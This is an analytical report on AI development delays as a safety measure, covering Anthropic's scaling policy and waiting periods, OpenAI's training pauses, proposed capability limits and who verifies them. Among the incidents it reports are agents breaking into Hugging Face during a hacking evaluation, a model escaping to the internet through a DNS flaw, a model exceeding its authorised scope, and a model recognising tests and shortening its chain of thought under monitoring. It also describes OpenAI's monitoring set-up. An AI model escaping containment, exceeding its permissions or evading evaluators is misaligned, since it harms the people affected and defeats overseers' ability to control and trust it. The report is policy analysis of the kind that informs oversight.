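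A commenter on LessWrong's page *ai arms race* suggests that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world at all. The racing game leaves this out, because safety in it only lowers a team's score. Safety measures that make an AI more effective set a team back by less than the time they take, and could even help it gain on rivals. A check for hidden sabotage probably improves effectiveness less than a check for ignored instructions.

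The game also has a single winner, whereas the market lead keeps changing. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held it for long, and Zvi expected Anthropic to recover with Opus 5.5. A company that falls behind by one release can usually catch up with the next.

This could change if AI starts to build its own successors. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, that is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If two companies follow the same path 14 days apart, the difference in ability between their systems widens as progress speeds up. If the first to arrive can also stop the others from catching up, the order of arrival matters more than anything else. A developer could then lose the race through a delay slightly longer than its lead, while a shorter delay would do little harm, and it doesn't know exactly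 how far ahead it is.

### A promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release certain models until it had adequate safeguards. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* (May 2025), the company argued that the pledge gave it a financial incentive to finish the safeguards in time, because it couldn't sell a new model without them. TIME also pointed out that Anthropic could change the policy at will and was the only judge of whether it complied.

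In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to the result of the racing game, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The policy is reasonable for a company whose rivals are habitually careless, since pausing alone would only put them ahead. But the promise is weakest when the race is closest, which is when the danger in the game is greatest. The incentive TIME described also weakens, because a company in a close race can now continue without the safeguards. Calvin lists the change among his complaints. Tech Trenches is harsher about a separate pledge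 by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Anthropic still delayed training after dropping the promise. It warned in its prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

The warning is good evidence that Anthropic takes the cost seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies use a prospectus to list almost everything that could go wrong. Wang and Soni, who saw an earlier draft, report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and didn't disclose the amount. They also cite analysts who doubt that any leading lab would slow down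 and risk giving its rivals an advantage.

Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to hurry. According to its registration statement, it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. A company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But investors could still sell their shares or refuse to put in more money. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* therefore treats the listing as a test of whether the market will pay more for safety. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the day the training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the first result is ambiguous.

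### The argument from China

An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so they wouldn't share the delay it caused. People most concerned about this argue that powerful AI will bring military and political power, and that a slower United States would let an authoritarian government get it first. The American lead already looks small. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. The claim supports the chip export restrictions that Anthropic favours, so the company isn't a neutral source.

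Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, many of the best of them Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months. A two-week check uses up about an eighth of that lead, while a hold as long as the one on Mythos uses up all of it. The estimate is only a rough guide to how far Chinese developers trail, because they may have better models that they haven't released.

Some delays also protect a lead. Anthropic postponed training to make its weights harder to steal, and a rival with the stolen weights would catch up at once. If a company has a 120-day lead and spends 40 days on security work that rules out theft, it keeps a lead of 80 days. The work gives it a longer expected lead only if the chance of theft would otherwise be above one in three. That is a high threshold, so the lead alone might not justify the work. The harm a thief could do with a model that has no safeguards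 strengthens the case.

Export controls are another way to make time for checks at home, because they slow the rival. In the racing game, raising A's lead from 0.3 to 0.45 lifts its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. But if the controls also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, A's safety falls back to 0.5. Thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but objects to the adversarial way Amodei's essay of that name presents the contest with China.

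He also objects that Amodei rules out most attempts to slow the race by saying that others will go ahead regardless. If each side uses this reasoning to justify its own speed, the prediction comes true. But rejecting the reasoning doesn't produce an agreement. Each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word, because a government can gain by cheating secretly, as B does in the example.

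### Benefits that arrive later

Delay also does harm that doesn't depend on rivals, because people wait longer for whatever good AI does. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel introduces Amodei as thinking that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is only a few years away. If that is right, the harm could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying the whole process by two weeks would lead to about 230,000 more deaths.

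The same benefits are also a reason for caution, because a disaster could destroy them permanently. If they would otherwise last T years at a steady rate, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of losing them by more than D/T:

| Delay | Counting 20 years of benefits | Counting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.19 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| One year | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

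Someone who cares mostly about people alive today should use a short time horizon and will need better evidence before accepting a long pause. A short check is easy to justify if it noticeably lowers the risk of a permanent disaster. Most checks probably don't, because few of the faults they look for could cause such a disaster.

The argument that delay denies the public benefits also weakens the argument that delay loses customers to rivals. If rivals are close enough to take a delayed developer's customers immediately, those customers are getting something nearly as good, and the public loses little. The public loses more when no rival offers anything comparable, but then the developer has enough of a lead to wait.

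Mythos was somewhere in between. In April 2026, according to R&D World, it scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming work, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 94.5%, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Programmers outside the partner group therefore had to wait for a real improvement. Scientists may have lost much less, although models that score so close to the maximum can still differ in ways that matter in research.

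## Delay as the purpose of a safety measure

So far, this report has treated delay as a drawback that a safety measure has to justify. Some people see delay as a benefit in itself because they think AI is improving faster than anyone can examine it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that the work of preventing harm "has time to keep up".

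A lasting slowdown does more for this purpose than a single pause. Suppose a company's new models raise 12 questions a month about hidden behaviour and its investigators can answer 8, so the backlog grows by 4 a month. If development stops for half a month, the investigators answer 4 questions while no new ones arrive. A month after development resumes, the backlog is back where it was. If the company instead slows down by a third for good, only 8 new questions arrive each month and the backlog stops growing. (This works less well if the investigators need the newest models for their own work, because the slowdown then delays the answers too.)

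Someone who values delay itself would subtract its benefit from c, the cost of a day's delay in the break-even condition. If the benefit exceeds the cost, c becomes negative, and even a check that finds nothing does some good. Slow methods still aren't better than fast ones, because a developer that wants an extra month can wait a month and use its fastest tools in that time.

Supporters disagree about how far to slow down. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time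 to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that current users could keep using the models they already have during a pause on more powerful ones.

### What a delay can block

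| What the developer delays | What can continue | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Internal use, research and training of the next model | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Use in capabilities research | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Training | Research with every model the company already has | OpenAI's pauses in August and September |

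Blocking a model's release does little by itself to slow development, because staff can still use the model to build its successors, as Anthropic's staff could with Mythos. If a rule delayed every release to customers by three months but let staff use the model immediately, the public would always be three months behind while research continued at full speed.

Companies' written rules also concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows Californian and European law, covers the models OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Calvin complains, in a list that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

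In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post, Brinton argues that the gap between internal and public models is itself harmful because it hides the state of the technology from everyone outside the company. He thinks it also intensifies the arms race, presumably because rivals have to guess what the others have. To measure the gap at Anthropic, he used METR's chart of the company's models and counted a model as internal from the day most employees could use it. Between late February and late September, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on a capability index.

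He proposes a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research and development. They could still sell everything they finish, and he expects the United States to keep its lead over China. He doesn't claim that the rule would slow AI enough by itself.

Under Brinton's rule, delaying a model's release would also delay research, which would give companies a strong reason to finish their safety checks. But it would give them an equally strong reason to release a model before it was ready. Internal and public use also carry different risks. Anthropic held Mythos back because strangers could use it for hacking, which is not the main danger when its own researchers use it. The rule would have forced Anthropic to choose between releasing the model to the public, including attackers, and doing without it in research for four months. A regulator would also have to decide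 whether a release to 50 partners counts as public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the response. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested behaviour and safeguards at a smaller scale. At publication, it was still moving work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The company wrote that all this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

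OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which starts with interpretability. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators. If the system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The classifiers use almost no computing power, so the investigators probably account for most of that.

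A second incident followed on September 20. A model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

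OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model that month, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. The halt prompted Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it didn't end work on that line of models. Figures that OpenAI published in November include GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though OpenAI may have done some of the training for these models before September.

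OpenAI then began to make training depend on evidence as well as time. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields, because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of capability.

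OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, groups the company's safeguards by stage: isolated systems during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI said safety cases and the demand for stronger evidence will slow its releases but let it proceed with more confidence.

Anthropic announced its delays on November 30 and says they followed no particular incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay to pretraining will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. During the pretraining delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though that count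 doesn't measure their severity. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 will follow, some of them leaders of capabilities research.

The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic may still use them for alignment, security and other safety work during the wait. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

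### How much a waiting period slows research

Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait longer. Developers could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Safety work would again be exempt. annawang's proposal instead starts a fixed testing period on the date the developer files a checkpoint with an auditor. This gives outsiders a record of when the wait began and allows testing to start before training is over.

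Neither kind of wait stops research, because staff go on working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work m times as fast as the old one. A wait of w days then sets research back by

w × (1 − 1/m)

days of work at the new speed:

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old speed | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
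| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Waiting for the checks slows research little while new models barely help researchers, and more as AI does more of the work. That is useful in a measure meant to slow AI that improves itself, and it fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The delays also add up over successive models.

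Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He estimates that a 14-day wait kept in force throughout would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so their result isn't independent evidence. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

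Häggström's simpler estimate is that the waits add up to 84 days if six more generations of Claude lead to a point of no return and no progress is made during each 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is lower because research continues during the waits with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The proposal falls short of its aim by any of these estimates. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope that pacing could gain "an extra year or two", but 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months for each model. The agency could order that, but the law would then depend mainly on the agency's discretion.

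The six-week delay to pretraining has even less effect by this measure. Because Anthropic's other research continues, Lifland's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He considers the 14-day wait more significant, provided the company keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

A developer could also weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps. If only "significantly greater" capabilities trigger the wait, splitting one large update into ten modest ones might avoid it. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

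### Whether anyone uses the time to investigate

A waiting period forbids a use of the model but doesn't require anyone to examine it, so the company could leave its investigators on other projects until the wait ended. If they did examine the model during the wait, their work wouldn't delay the research any further, and the manager could object only to their salaries, not to lost time. The ten investigators in the earlier example could finish their set-up and follow 100 leads in a 14-day wait, about 760 in a 60-day wait, and nearly 1,200 in a 90-day wait.

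Extra time also doesn't help if the tests can't show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra in which the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote a much shorter one. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. As with Mythos Preview, more of the same tests would probably not have settled whether it was safe. Time to develop a method that works on a model aware of testing might have helped, but nobody can promise one by a given date.

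A safety case deals with this better, because the developer has to present evidence before training continues, however long that takes. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes it. thezvi has a similar concern about the risk assessments Amodei wants the law to require, because he can't see how to specify a report that a company would find hard to game. Detection rates on faults planted by outsiders would be harder to fake.

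If interpretability tools become much faster, a check that now takes two months might take two days. Someone who wants developers to wait only so that the check can be done should then let them go ahead on the third day, but anyone who also wants to slow AI down should want them to keep waiting, because faster checks would otherwise nearly eliminate the delay just as AI research was speeding up.

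Under a fixed 60-day wait, a developer gains no time by making its tools faster, and might stop trying. If the wait instead ends when the check does, the developer gains from faster tools but also from a hasty check. A rule could combine the two by setting a minimum wait of, say, 30 days and keeping the model out of capabilities research until it has also passed the check. Faster tools would then shorten the wait, though never below the minimum, and investigators who finished early could look for faults that weren't on their list. The length of the minimum would depend on how much delay is worth for its own sake, which interpretability results can't determine.

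### Limits based on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers agree on a level of capability they won't exceed until they can monitor their models better. He would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.99.

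According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a prediction error of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These errors correspond to a typical probability for the right token of 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the mathematical model and about 50% for the range Pachocki gives.

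The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Developers could go past the first limit only after reaching a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects AI to help with this safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep up if pretraining speeds up. He thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances could begin in 2027.

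Unlike a waiting period, such a limit makes the length of the delay depend on what people have learned. It would lift after a month if better interpretability tools gave developers a reliable monitor by then, but would stay for five years if nobody found one sooner. The manager who objects to the delay would therefore have a reason to pay for more research on examining the current model, since that would be the fastest way to train the next one.

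The measurement is the weak part because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln(p) of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model scores 0.90, close to GPT-4, and the second scores 0.69, inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters in a shared text would remove this difference, though not the advantage of a model that had trained on similar text.

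A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI made in those years by training models to reason. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity. The limit would have to rely heavily on those measurements.

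No other developer had publicly agreed to the idea when The Vanguard USA reported on it. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed shared limits, the first of which would depend on how well people can monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on their essay, notes that they didn't specify how the limits would be enforced. It adds that OpenAI's scores come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

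Amodei also wants thresholds, set by a government agency, and prefers them to caps on computing power. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap limits the speed of research whether or not anyone can judge a model's safety, which is an advantage if the available tests are as inconclusive as they were for Astra.

### Who checks the delay

Tech Trenches makes the most direct criticism of Anthropic's measures, which is that nobody outside the company can confirm them. Outsiders won't see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic hasn't said that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the new model. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement has legal consequences.

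Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, and both companies have begun to let them in. METR spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including Goodfire, which will study the internals of its models, and Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Checking whether a company observed a waiting period should need less access than judging a model's safety, because an evaluator mainly needs the job logs and the date when training ended.

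Without an exemption for safety work, the wait would block the investigation it is meant to allow time for. But the limits of that exemption are harder to enforce. A team could use the new model to build a better reward model, which might make the next model both more honest and more capable. Anthropic decides for itself whether such work is exempt. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it.

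People can apply a rough test without agreeing on every case. If "safety" jobs rose from 6% of Anthropic's research computing, the share seen in July, to 40% during each waiting period and then fell back, an evaluator should ask what those jobs were. The rise could be innocent, because safety teams would naturally do as much as possible while they had the new model to themselves.

A legally required wait gives some of these decisions to a regulator, which worries other critics. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and doesn't explain how to hold the officials accountable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also expects the large laboratories to write rules that keep others out. Lifland agrees that giving a government power to block models has "many huge problems",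 and thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still prefers giving a government that power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The proposals differ in how much power they give officials. An official who enforces a 60-day wait has little discretion. One who can extend the wait, or decide whether safeguards are good enough for a model to cross a threshold, has much more room to favour or punish a company. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary and secret decisions. Published reasons, a right of appeal and a deadline for each extension would help, but they would also make it easier for a company to wear the regulator down.

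### What happens when the wait ends

Progress may also jump once a delay ends. Häggström's estimate of 84 days assumes that no "technological overhang" builds up, meaning progress that is ready to happen as soon as a restriction is lifted. During a 14-day wait, researchers can design experiments for the new model and start them all on the fifteenth day. If a 60-day wait would otherwise set them back by 20 days and this preparation recovers half of that, the setback is 10 days.

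A training pause creates a different kind of overhang. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the earlier calculations assumed, Anthropic's six-week delay gives the model that starts training in January the equivalent of about 13% more computing power. That model arrives later than one started in November would have, but it improves more on its predecessor. For people trying to keep up with capabilities, one large step can be worse than two small ones, because they have no model in between to learn from.

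Preparation can recover lost time, but it doesn't normally put a developer ahead of where it would have been without the delay. Exempt safety work also builds up, so the safety tools can be better by the time the restriction lifts. Regulators can reduce the jump by lifting the restriction gradually. A new model might first help with a tenth of the company's capabilities research, then half, while investigators watch what it does. Pachocki's series of limits would have a similar effect if the limits were close enough together, whereas a single limit held for years would let a great deal of unused hardware and research build up.
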